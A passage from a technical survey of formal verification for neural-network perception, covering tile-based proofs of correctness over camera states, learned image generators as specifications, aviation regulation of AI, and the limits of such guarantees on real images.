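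One of the documents, a 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI, does touch on correctness. It defines robustness for classifiers as the ability to consistently classify known inputs and inputs within a certain range. Wang and colleagues take this to mean classifying them correctly. Even on that reading, the requirement covers only inputs that are not very different from familiar ones, so it is closer to certified accuracy than to correctness across an operating domain.

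ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its 2022 draft defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". A range of camera angles fits this definition well, because an angle is an attribute of the environment. An L-infinity ball is harder to fit, since "no pixel differs by more than 8/255" describes an image file rather than the camera's surroundings. The draft also ties robustness to the domain in which a network operates, so a proof is of little use until someone has established that domain.

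EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published a proposal covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month consultation period. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Halldale also reports that the framework sorts AI systems by how much authority they have, and adjusts the assurance requirements further according to their effect on safety.

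EASA explains that the proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 15, in that section, requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. Because these are separate requirements, a company could not reasonably offer a robustness proof as its evidence of accuracy.

EASA addresses its objectives to applicants, so the company seeking approval must justify the perturbation range. For a range of camera angles, engineers could measure how much the mount flexes in flight and how precisely mechanics can align it, then add a margin. Durand and colleagues give no such reason for 10 centimetres or 1 degree, which is acceptable in a demonstration but would not be in an application.

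## A simulated road scene, 2019: specifying correctness itself

A certificate for a range of camera movements still starts from a labelled photograph. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) started instead from the camera's position and direction. A program can compute the image the camera would record for any such position and direction, and those values are the right answer for that image. This let them prove a limit on a network's error for every image in its operating domain.

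### States, images and right answers

The specification has two ingredients. The first is a set S of states of the world, in which each state s has a right answer λ(s). The second is an observation process g, where g(s) is the set of images that the camera might record in state s. (It is a set because a noisy sensor can record different images of the same scene.) The network f is correct within a tolerance Δ if

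|f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ Δ for every state s in S and every image x in g(s).

For a classifier, the condition is simply that f(x) equals λ(s).

This specification uses geometry to get from a position to an image, so nobody has to write down the true labelling. Getting from an image to a position is the hard problem that the network is there to solve. As with ACAS Xu, an engineer can describe the domain in physical quantities.

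If two states can produce the same image, the network's output must be within Δ of both right answers. No network can meet the specification when those answers are more than 2Δ apart. This is reasonable, because the image doesn't contain enough information to tell which answer is right.

### One tile, worked through

S contains infinitely many states, so Yang and Rinard check them in groups. Their algorithm, Tiler, has five steps:

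1. Cut S into small regions, called tiles, that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest right answers, l and u.
3. Calculate the range of values that each pixel can take as the state varies within the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every image the tile can produce.
4. Use a verifier to find the network's lowest and highest outputs on that box, l′ and u′.
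5. Take the larger of u′ − l and u − l′ as the tile's error bound. The largest bound over all tiles is the maximum error for the whole domain.

Suppose a camera's position s ranges from 0 to 1, and the camera records two pixels, a = s and b = 1 − s. A network estimates the position as 1.4a + 0.4b − 0.35. For any image the camera can record, this equals s + 0.05, so the network always overestimates by 0.05.

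For the tile of positions from 0.4 to 0.5, the right answers and pixel a both range from 0.4 to 0.5, and pixel b ranges from 0.5 to 0.6. The lowest output on this box of pixel values is 0.56 + 0.20 − 0.35 = 0.41, and the highest is 0.70 + 0.24 − 0.35 = 0.59. The error bound is the larger of 0.59 − 0.4 and 0.5 − 0.41, which is 0.19.

This bound is nearly four times the true error, for two reasons. It compares the highest output with the lowest right answer, which adds the width of the tile, 0.1, even though the two belong to different positions. The other 0.04 comes from images in the box that no position produces, such as (0.5, 0.6). Thinner tiles reduce both effects. The bound is 0.12 for tiles 0.05 wide and 0.064 for tiles 0.01 wide. It is the same for every tile in this example, so checking 100 tiles of width 0.01 proves that the network is off by at most 0.064 at every position.

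Step 4 is an ordinary verification problem, much like proving a property of a norm ball. But the box comes from a range of positions, so it needs no dataset image at its centre and no manual labels. Every image in the domain comes from some state, and every state lies in some tile, so the boxes together cover every image in the domain.

A classifier passes on a tile if the right label has the highest score throughout the box. A tile that contains states with two different right labels cannot pass. If the classifier detects whether a runway is visible, the tiles at the distance where the right label changes would therefore stay unverified. An engineer can narrow this unverified band by using thinner tiles, and a perfect classifier could still pass on both sides of it.

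### The road

Yang and Rinard's main case study is a straight, flat road with a centreline and two side lines, seen by a camera at a fixed height. The state consists of the camera's sideways offset from the centreline, from −40 to 40 units, and its viewing angle, from −60 to 60 degrees. One unit is roughly 5 centimetres, so the camera is a metre above the road and up to two metres from the centreline, and each lane is 2.5 metres wide.

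The images are grayscale, 32 by 32 pixels. To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera until it meets the road or the sky, and takes the brightness there. The sky is black, the road dark grey, the centreline light grey and the side lines white.

The same geometry gives the pixel ranges for a tile. As the camera moves within the tile, the point where a ray meets the road moves over a small area. Brightness depends only on how far to the side that point lies. Yang and Rinard show that the point's furthest left and right positions each occur at one of at most six camera positions, so the calculation is quick and exact. For a pixel that shows the edge of the centreline about 28 units ahead, a tile of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees moves the point sideways by at most about 0.15 units, and the brightness changes by at most 0.03.

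That range is narrow because the lines in this scene have blurred edges two units wide. If the edges were perfectly sharp, a pixel near one could jump from road to line within even the thinnest tile.

The network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and it outputs estimates of the offset and the angle. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 computed images. They then divided the domain into 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles and solved four optimisation problems for each tile to find the lowest and highest value of each output. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

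| | Offset (units) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limit on the error, whole domain | 12.66 | 7.13° |
| Proven limit, best 99% of the domain | 2.65 | 3.69° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08° |

The true maximum error in the offset is between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or 46 and 63 centimetres. That is around a fifth to a quarter of a lane, which may well be too much for steering a car. The proof bounds the error separately for each tile, so it shows where the network is weak, which a robustness proof could not have done. Sampling also found large errors in most of the tiles with large bounds.

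Tile size has a large effect on verification time. Yang and Rinard measured the share of the domain for which they could prove errors below 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees. It was 13.5 per cent with tiles 0.4 on a side, 85.2 per cent with tiles of 0.2, and 99.7 per cent with tiles of 0.05, which took 45.5 hours. They got the same result in about 9 hours by starting with tiles of 0.2 and splitting only those that failed or timed out. Very large tiles were also slow, for the same reason that large norm balls are.

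### Images that belong to no state

The guarantee covers only images that some state in S can produce, so a system in use needs a way to detect images that fall outside this set. In the first version of the paper, Yang and Rinard wrote that they knew of no computationally practical exact test for this, even for this simple road. Instead, they check whether the new image lies in any of the boxes that Tiler has stored.

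In the two-pixel example, the image (0.9, 0.9) lies in no box, so the check flags it. No position produces the image (0.41, 0.51), but it passes when the tiles are 0.1 wide. It fails when they are 0.01 wide. An image that wrongly passes still shares a box with a legitimate image, so the network's outputs for both lie in the range that the verifier found for that box.

Searching all 960,000 boxes took 1.04 seconds per image. If the image is legitimate, the true position must lie within 12.66 units and 7.13 degrees of the network's estimate, so only the tiles in that area need checking. Checking only those tiles reduced the time to 0.04 seconds.

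Yang and Rinard tried the check on 500 legitimate images, 500 with random noise added to every pixel, and 500 of a different road, which was wider and had a double centreline. It made no mistakes. The noisy images were an easy test, because the upper half of every legitimate image is completely black and almost any noise there puts an image outside every box. The different road was a better test, but the result also shows that the domain is narrow, since a double centreline is enough to put a road outside it.

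### A laser scanner and three signs

A revised version of the paper adds a network that classifies a sign as square, triangular or round from LiDAR measurements. The LiDAR sensor measures distances with 32 × 32 laser beams. It is 30 to 60 units from the sign and up to 45 degrees to either side.

The noise in the measurements follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. It has no upper limit, so no finite box can contain every possible measurement. Yang and Rinard extended each beam's range by five standard deviations in both directions. At any position, all 1,024 measurements then fall inside the box with a probability above 99.9 per cent, and the guarantee holds with that probability.

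They tested an ordinary network and a binarised one, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 and whose units output only 0 or 1. Binarised networks suit a different kind of verifier, which works with true-or-false statements.

| Network | Tiles per shape | Time | Share of domain verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 4.8 hours | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 9.9 hours | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | split as needed | 2.1 hours | 98.6% |
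| Binarised | 5,400 | 35 seconds | 96.3% |
| Binarised | 21,600 | 181 seconds | 98.3% |
| Binarised | split as needed | 35 seconds | 98.3% |

The verifier proved the ordinary network correct on triangles from every position. In the tiles that failed, it found inputs that the network gets wrong, but some of these did not look like the sign. They came from the part of the box that the tile's real images don't fill, so they are weak evidence about the network. Others did look like the right shape, and the network may have a real weakness on those.

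### What the proof depends on

Both case studies are extremely simple. The road has no bends, other cars, shadows or weather, and the brightness never changes. A real photograph with a grey sky would fall outside the domain.

The camera model also has to be exactly right, and the box check cannot always detect an error in it. Suppose the camera is mounted at half the assumed height, above a road with lanes and lines half as wide. Everything is then half as far away in the same directions, so the image is identical to one from the assumed scene. It passes the check, and the network outputs twice the true offset, although the proof is still valid for the scenes the engineers described.

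The number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the camera's height could also vary, and 100 steps were enough to cover it, the road would need 96 million tiles, and the calculation would take about two months at the same speed instead of 15 hours. Adding the camera's tilt, with another 100 steps, would increase the time to 17 years. Splitting tiles only where necessary reduces their number, but it still grows exponentially. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well when the state has few dimensions, however many pixels the image has. For larger state spaces, they suggest verifying selected regions.

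A few numbers can describe a landing approach to a known runway, at least in fixed weather, but nobody has a short list of numbers that describes every street. Some researchers have therefore replaced the exact camera model with a learned image generator, while others have extended the exact method to more complicated scenes.

### Scenes with moving parts

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) had already used an exact model of LiDAR imaging to prove safety properties of a robot. It divided the robot's workspace into regions where the LiDAR image follows a linear formula. The properties concerned the behaviour of the whole system, not the network's answer to a single image. This is useful for controllers because several steering commands may be acceptable in the same situation.

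Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, took the same view of controllers whose only input is camera images. They tested three standard simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, an arm with two links. Rotating the whole picture can't reproduce Acrobot's movements, because the second link turns about a joint that moves with the first link.

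They therefore cut the picture into parts and treat each part separately:

1. Start with a range of states, such as 45 to 50 degrees for the first link and 10 to 13 degrees for the second.
2. Use DeepG, the program for certifying rotations, to enclose each part's pixels between straight lines.
3. Combine the parts into one picture, allowing for which part covers which.
4. Pass the pixel bounds through the network to find the range of forces it may apply.
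5. Pass those forces through the equations of motion to find the range of states at the next moment, and start again from there.

The result is a sequence of boxes that are certain to contain every state the system can reach, so an engineer can check whether any box includes an unsafe state. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the picture took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot.

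The boxes get looser at every step because each is computed from the previous one, including its slack. The effect was strongest for Acrobot's second link. Larger images also tended to give looser bounds, but each image size had its own trained controller, which may account for some of the difference.

Estornell and colleagues report the same main limitations as the road study. The method needs a known state, known equations of motion and a scene that divides neatly into parts. They conclude that it suits simulations but that real-world use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

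### Scenes built from photographs

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the images of much richer scenes, represented with Gaussian splats, which are large collections of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs. A program can learn the blobs from ordinary photographs. To compute a pixel, a renderer projects every blob onto the image, works out how opaque each one is at that pixel, and blends their colours from front to back.

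The blending is hard to bound because a moving camera can change which blob is in front. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be at the front, a crude calculation allows all three colours at full strength at once, so the pixel's upper limit is white. Li and colleagues compare the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them, which gives the same image but tighter limits. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper limit for red at one pixel from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

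The next table shows results for whole scenes. The gap is the average distance between a pixel's highest and lowest possible colours, from 0 (no uncertainty) to 1.73 (any colour possible). Distances are in each scene's own units.

| Scene | Camera range | Time | Proven gap | Gap found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | position, 0.1 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Simulated airport | position, 0.5 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
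| Simulated airport | rotation, 0.06° | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Real garden | position, 0.05 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Real tree stump | position, 0.002 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The method can handle large scenes, since the airport has 878,217 blobs. But for the airport and the two real scenes, the proven gaps are 9 to 20 times those found by sampling. With a gap of 1.10, the garden's box includes a huge variety of images unrelated to a garden, and a verifier would probably find a counterexample among them for almost any network. Thinner tiles would reduce the gaps but take longer. For one scene of pine trees, going from 100 to 200 tiles reduced the gap only from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

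Long, thin blobs were one cause of loose limits, so Li and colleagues retrained a scene to avoid them. The researchers can also vary the scene itself, for example by moving the trees up to a metre or changing their colour.

This first paper bounds images but does not verify any network. In a follow-up, also called *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass the image bounds through networks that classify objects or estimate the camera's position. Their conference slides describe the aim as finding the camera positions and scenes for which a network's predictions are reliably correct, and those for which they are not. Yang and Rinard asked the same question about their road, but a scene learned from photographs only approximates the real place. The proofs cover the images the program would draw from each position, and do not limit how much those images may differ from what a camera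 there would record.

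## A taxiing aircraft and other cases, 2019 to 2026: a learned image generator in place of the camera

An exact camera model needs the geometry of everything in view, which engineers seldom have outside a simulator. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system may encounter in the real world. Several groups have therefore trained an image generator on labelled pictures and used it as the observation process. Because the generator is also a neural network, a verifier can process it together with the network under test.

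### A runway drawn from four numbers

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (This is Sydney Katz of Stanford. Guy Katz was the first author of *Reluplex*.) The aircraft, a Cessna 208B, taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Software crops each picture, converts it to grayscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ, the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

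φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres to the positive side and pointing straight ahead, it steers by −3.7 degrees, back towards the centreline.

Earlier tests had found sequences of pixel noise that steer such an aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues wanted a guarantee instead of a search for failures, and one that covered changes that noise does not represent, such as different runway markings. They collected 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft at random positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and random headings up to 30 degrees off it.

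They used these images to train a generative adversarial network, which consists of a discriminator and a generator. The discriminator receives an image and a state (p and θ) and learns to tell simulator images from generated ones. The generator receives a state and learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as simulator images. It also takes two latent variables, numbers with no assigned meaning that can account for other differences between images of the same state. The main such difference here is the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

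This generator was too complicated for most verifiers, so the researchers trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 ReLU units, to copy its output. They also tried training a simple generator directly against the discriminator, but it produced only views from between the dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any picture with a dash.

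### From one cell to the whole path

When the generator's output feeds into the controller, the two form one network with four inputs: p, θ and the latent variables. Katz and colleagues verified it as follows:

1. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees.
2. For each cell, use a verifier with branch and bound to find the lowest and highest steering angles, over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
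3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could occupy one time step later.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell to find everywhere the aircraft could go.

For example, for a cell with p between 5.0 and 5.2 metres and θ between 0 and 0.5 degrees, the verifier might find steering angles between −4.5 and −3.0 degrees. At this speed, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the heading changes each second by about the steering angle. After one second, p lies between 5.00 and 5.24 metres and θ between −4.5 and −2.5 degrees. The aircraft could be in any of the dozen or so cells that overlap these ranges.

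The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline. To prove that the aircraft stays between them, the program marks every cell beyond the edges, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway, even if the latent variables change arbitrarily at every step. The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive for cells in which the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

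The researchers also proved that the aircraft moves to the middle. They started with every position on the runway and every heading within 10 degrees of straight, and calculated the set of cells the aircraft could occupy at each later moment. After 16 seconds this set had shrunk to a small region near the centreline and stopped changing. (The starting set includes aircraft at the very edge that point outwards, so some of them may briefly leave the runway first.)

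Neither property requires accurate estimates of p and θ. The network's estimates are noisy on both simulator and generated images, and the proof allows errors that later steering corrects.

### Lane lines, digits and weather

When a network's estimate is the final output, an image generator can replace the exact camera model in Yang and Rinard's specification. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) did this in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* for a network that uses black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels to estimate a car's distance from a lane line. The generator draws the line for any distance and angle, and the network's estimate must be within 25 centimetres of the distance given to the generator. They divided the distances and angles into 400 cells, proved the property for 218, found counterexamples in 56 and could not settle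 the other 126. The calculation took 208 hours.

The counterexamples were close to the line at negative angles and about 3 metres from it at positive ones. Serrano and colleagues ran a second experiment with breaks in the line and a latent variable for the width of the breaks. They proved only 89 of 242 cells, even with a tolerance of 50 centimetres.

Handwritten digits have no position or angle to use as an input. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, trained a generator G_c for each digit c that turns random numbers z into pictures of that digit. They call a classifier f δ-correct if

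the probability that f(G_c(z)) = c is at least 1 − δ, for every digit c.

Ten thousand random pictures are enough to estimate this probability to within about one percentage point. A stricter version also requires the answer to stay the same for all z′ within ε of z. Checking that would take tens of thousands of verifier runs, each lasting up to a few minutes, so Fijalkow and Gupta only searched for counterexamples, which they found in under a minute. Their results are therefore measured rather than proved. One small classifier scored 99.8 per cent on the MNIST test set, 98.9 per cent on pictures from generators trained on ordinary digits, and 92.8 per cent when the generators were also trained on rotated, slanted and shifted digits.

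Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, kept the labelled photograph and used a generator only for the change. They trained it on pairs of original and altered images, for example with and without fog. Given an original x, it produces altered versions G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)z), where μ(x) is the average change for that image in latent space, σ(x) is the spread, and z says how far to depart from the average. The specification is

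f(G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)z)) = t(x) for every z of length at most δ.

Image generators usually end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. A verifier can enclose the curve between straight lines, as it does for a ReLU. If this produces a false counterexample, Wu and colleagues' method tightens the enclosure around that point and tries again.

For slanted MNIST digits, they certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images at δ = 0.1, 4 at δ = 0.2 and none at δ = 0.5. For fog on CIFAR-10, the figures were 84, 64 and 11. The certificates cover changes close to the average one. Since z is measured in standard deviations, a random change falls within 0.1 of the average only 8 per cent of the time with one latent variable, and less often with more. Unlike a range of angles, δ has no physical unit. The training pairs also came from image-editing code, so the fog was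 synthetic. DeepG can verify the formula for slanting directly.

The experiments do show that a proof can reveal differences that sampling misses. Two classifiers trained differently had nearly the same accuracy on generated slanted digits, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent. At δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 37.0 per cent of images for one and 73.8 per cent for the other, though verifier timeouts may explain some of that difference.

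### Leaving the generator out of the proof

Pictures of faces vary in ways that are harder to write down than a slant. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) verified classifiers along a line in latent space between two pictures, for example to check that a classifier for baldness keeps its answer as a head turns. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, raised three objections to putting a generator in front of the network like this:

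- The chosen set of latent values may leave out some of the intended images and include others that nobody intended.
- The generator may be unable to draw a change. If it gives everyone the same glasses, a verifier may wrongly conclude that the classifier is insensitive to glasses.
- Passing a set of inputs through the generator as well as the network takes a lot of computation.

They instead cut the network in two. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the later ones turn the features into a label. They attach an extra layer that converts features into latent values and can be run backwards. An engineer chooses a set of latent values, such as all those between the values for a front view and a side view of a car, and runs the layer backwards to get a set of features. The verifier then checks only the later layers. Training and drawing counterexamples still require a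 generator, but the proof doesn't depend on the quality of its pictures. In their tests, a single extra layer was enough for good reconstructions.

This answers the objections about missing changes and computing time. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of sets that leave out intended images, and they offer measurements of how well a set captures the intended variation.

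They also discuss the concern that the network under test helps to define its own specification. They reply that the early layers and the extra layer together act as an encoder, like the separate encoder in earlier methods. But here the encoder includes part of the network under test. If the early layers give a side view the features of some other object, the chosen set may not contain that view's features, and the proof will not cover the mistake. Geng and colleagues' activation patterns had a similar weakness.

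### What the 2026 tools could solve

The annual competition includes three benchmarks with generators, and Ladner and colleagues report the results for 2026.

| Benchmark | Property | Instances | Best result | Tools with that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | steering network stays close to a linear formula | 60 | 59 proofs, 1 counterexample | 9 |
| Distribution shift | digit keeps its label when slanted | 72 | 64 proofs, 8 counterexamples | 6 |
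| cGAN | picture of a car matches the requested distance | 21 | 8 proofs, 12 counterexamples | 2 |

LinearizeNN uses the joined generator and controller from the taxiing study. The distribution-shift benchmark comes from the team behind the Marabou verifier and uses the same kind of learned slant as Wu and colleagues. Both benchmarks were easy for the best tools. Even SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, solved 61 of the 72 distribution-shift instances, though it solved only 15 of the 60 in LinearizeNN.

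Part of the reason is that few inputs vary. LinearizeNN has four inputs and cGAN has five. The distribution-shift network has 792, but 784 of them hold the original digit and stay fixed. The cGAN networks are much larger, with up to 68 million parameters, and some include transformers, yet two tools solved 20 of the 21 instances. At this scale, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to generator-based verification.

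A proof on the cGAN benchmark may also establish little about real pictures. The benchmark's generator produces an image of the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance, and its discriminator uses the image to estimate that distance. The property requires the two distances to match. But the networks were trained together, so a proof shows that they are consistent with each other, and the distances could match even if a person would judge the distance in the image differently.

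### Recognising a bend from inside the network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoided generated pictures altogether. They studied an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs the next point for a car to drive to and the direction to face. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. Since nobody can define "the road bends right" in pixels, they trained a second network to recognise it:

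1. People label road images according to whether the road bends right.
2. A small network, here called the recogniser, learns to reproduce these labels from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers.
3. A program records the range of each of those values over the training images, and the range of the differences between neighbouring values.
4. A verifier looks for values within these ranges that make the recogniser answer "bends right" and the remaining layers output "far left".

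If no such values exist, the property holds for every image that the recogniser accepts and whose values fall within the ranges. A monitor in the car gives a warning when an image's values fall outside the ranges. The verifier processes only the last few layers, so the size of the image doesn't matter. Cheng and colleagues chose ranges from training images because a verifier that allows every combination of pixels always finds counterexamples that experts reject, such as images with no texture.

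They proved the property about steering far left, using images from a section of the German A9 motorway. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends right, and suspected a limitation of the network itself. The recogniser did little better than chance on some conditions, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, apparently because the last layers no longer contained that information.

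The proof assumes that the recogniser is right about every possible image, but this assumption can fail. Suppose a late layer has two values, u between 0 and 1 and v between 0 and 0.5, and the steering output is u − v, with positive numbers meaning right. The recogniser reports "bends right" when u is at least 0.6. The steering is then at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves, under that assumption, that the car never steers left on a right-hand bend. But suppose glare on a real right-hand bend produces u = 0.3 and v = 0.5. Because the steering and the recogniser both depend on this layer, the car steers left and the recogniser reports no bend. The monitor gives no warning because both values are in range.

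Cheng and colleagues allow for such errors with a weaker, statistical guarantee. Provided the network behaves safely on the training images that the recogniser gets wrong, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the recogniser misses. If a tenth of images show such bends and the recogniser misses 2 per cent of them, γ is 0.2 per cent. Estimating γ requires a labelled sample from the operating domain.

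### How close the generated pictures are

In the taxiing study, four numbers determine each generated image, so a 128-pixel camera image will almost never match one exactly. Taken literally, the proof covers almost none of the images the aircraft will receive. It is useful only if the controller responds to real images much as it does to the nearest generated ones.

Katz and colleagues used a verifier to measure this gap. For each of the 10,000 training images, they found the closest image in L2 distance that the generator could produce for the same state. Their recall metric is the share of training images within a chosen distance r of a generated one. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The generator with mode collapse did clearly worse, so the metric can detect missing content. But they measured recall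 on the generator's own training images, which came from a simulator. Images from another part of the runway would have been a harder test, and photographs would have been harder than either.

Serrano and colleagues compared their training images with the generator's copies using structural similarity, a standard score on which 1 means identical, and got 0.823. Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to judge 100 generated digits, and they identified 96 correctly. This tests whether the pictures look like digits, but not whether they include all the ways people write them. A generator that drew the same clear 7 every time would pass. The classifiers matched the intended digit about 99 per cent of the time, more often than people did, which suggests that some generated pictures have wrong labels.

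A network may still fail on a real image that is close to a generated one, because adversarial examples are also close to images that the network handles correctly. To extend the proof to real images within r of a generated one, the verifier could check a norm ball of radius r around every generated image. Alternatively, if the network has a known Lipschitz constant L, the proof could allow an extra error of L × r in the estimates. Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with noise as future work. Norm balls would have a sensible purpose here, since r would be based on the measured distance between real and generated images rather than on convention.

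Unrealistic pictures are less dangerous than missing ones, because they make the property harder to prove. After their first verification runs, Katz and colleagues noticed flawed pictures at the extremes of the latent variables and cut the range of each from ±1 to ±0.8. The proof therefore no longer covered pictures from 36 per cent of the original latent space. They checked that recall had hardly changed, a necessary precaution when researchers narrow a specification after seeing the results.

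### When both networks learn from the same pictures

Serrano and colleagues trained the generator and the distance estimator on the same 10,000 images. If such a collection contains no pictures taken at dusk, the generator can't produce them and the estimator hasn't learned to handle them. The proof then leaves out the conditions in which the estimator is most likely to fail.

Errors in the labels can also cancel out. Suppose someone measures every distance to the lane line from the wrong point on the car, so that all the labels are 20 centimetres too small. Asked for a line at 1 metre, the generator draws one at 1.2 metres. The estimator has learned from the same labels and answers "1 metre". The verifier finds no error, yet on the road the estimate is always 20 centimetres out. (Labels from a simulator, which Serrano and colleagues used, don't have this problem.)

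Fijalkow and Gupta tested how much the training data affects the scores by training two sets of generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection. Every classifier scored nearly the same with both sets, and Fijalkow and Gupta concluded that the choice of generator matters little if it is reasonably good. But both halves came from the same collection, so they would share its gaps. Adding rotated, slanted and shifted digits to the generators' training data lowered one classifier's score by six percentage points. The scores seem to depend considerably on the kinds of digits in the training data, but little on the particular examples of each kind.

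### Replies, and a theorem about the gap

Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that a failed proof produces an image that a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This is an advantage over a norm ball, whose counterexamples often look like the original image. A successful proof, however, produces no image to inspect, and a proof is more likely to succeed if the generator cannot produce the difficult cases.

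They also point out, correctly, that specifications in formal verification often fail to match reality. But engineers could discuss the ACAS Xu properties in terms of distances and angles, whereas nobody can read a generator's weights and notice that fog is missing. Wu and colleagues therefore want people to check the generator's pictures as well as the counterexamples, and to keep revising the specification. Serrano and colleagues expect better generators to help, and report that theirs drew correct views from camera angles missing from its training images.

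A theorem by Wong and Kolter, which Wu and colleagues cite, offers a mathematical limit on the gap. If the generator's average training loss over the whole population of image pairs is low enough, then with high probability, for a real altered image x̃ of an original x, there is some z with

length of z ≤ α and distance from G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)z) to x̃ ≤ β,

where α and β are constants that depend on the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this result, still subject to favourable training conditions. To reach real images, a proof would have to cover every z up to length α, and also every image within β of the generated ones. Wu and colleagues verified only the generated images themselves, and warn that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice. Researchers can estimate the loss over a population only from a sample of it, and the population has to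 be the right one. For a generator trained on computed fog, the theorem limits the distance to other computed fog, not to photographs of a foggy road.
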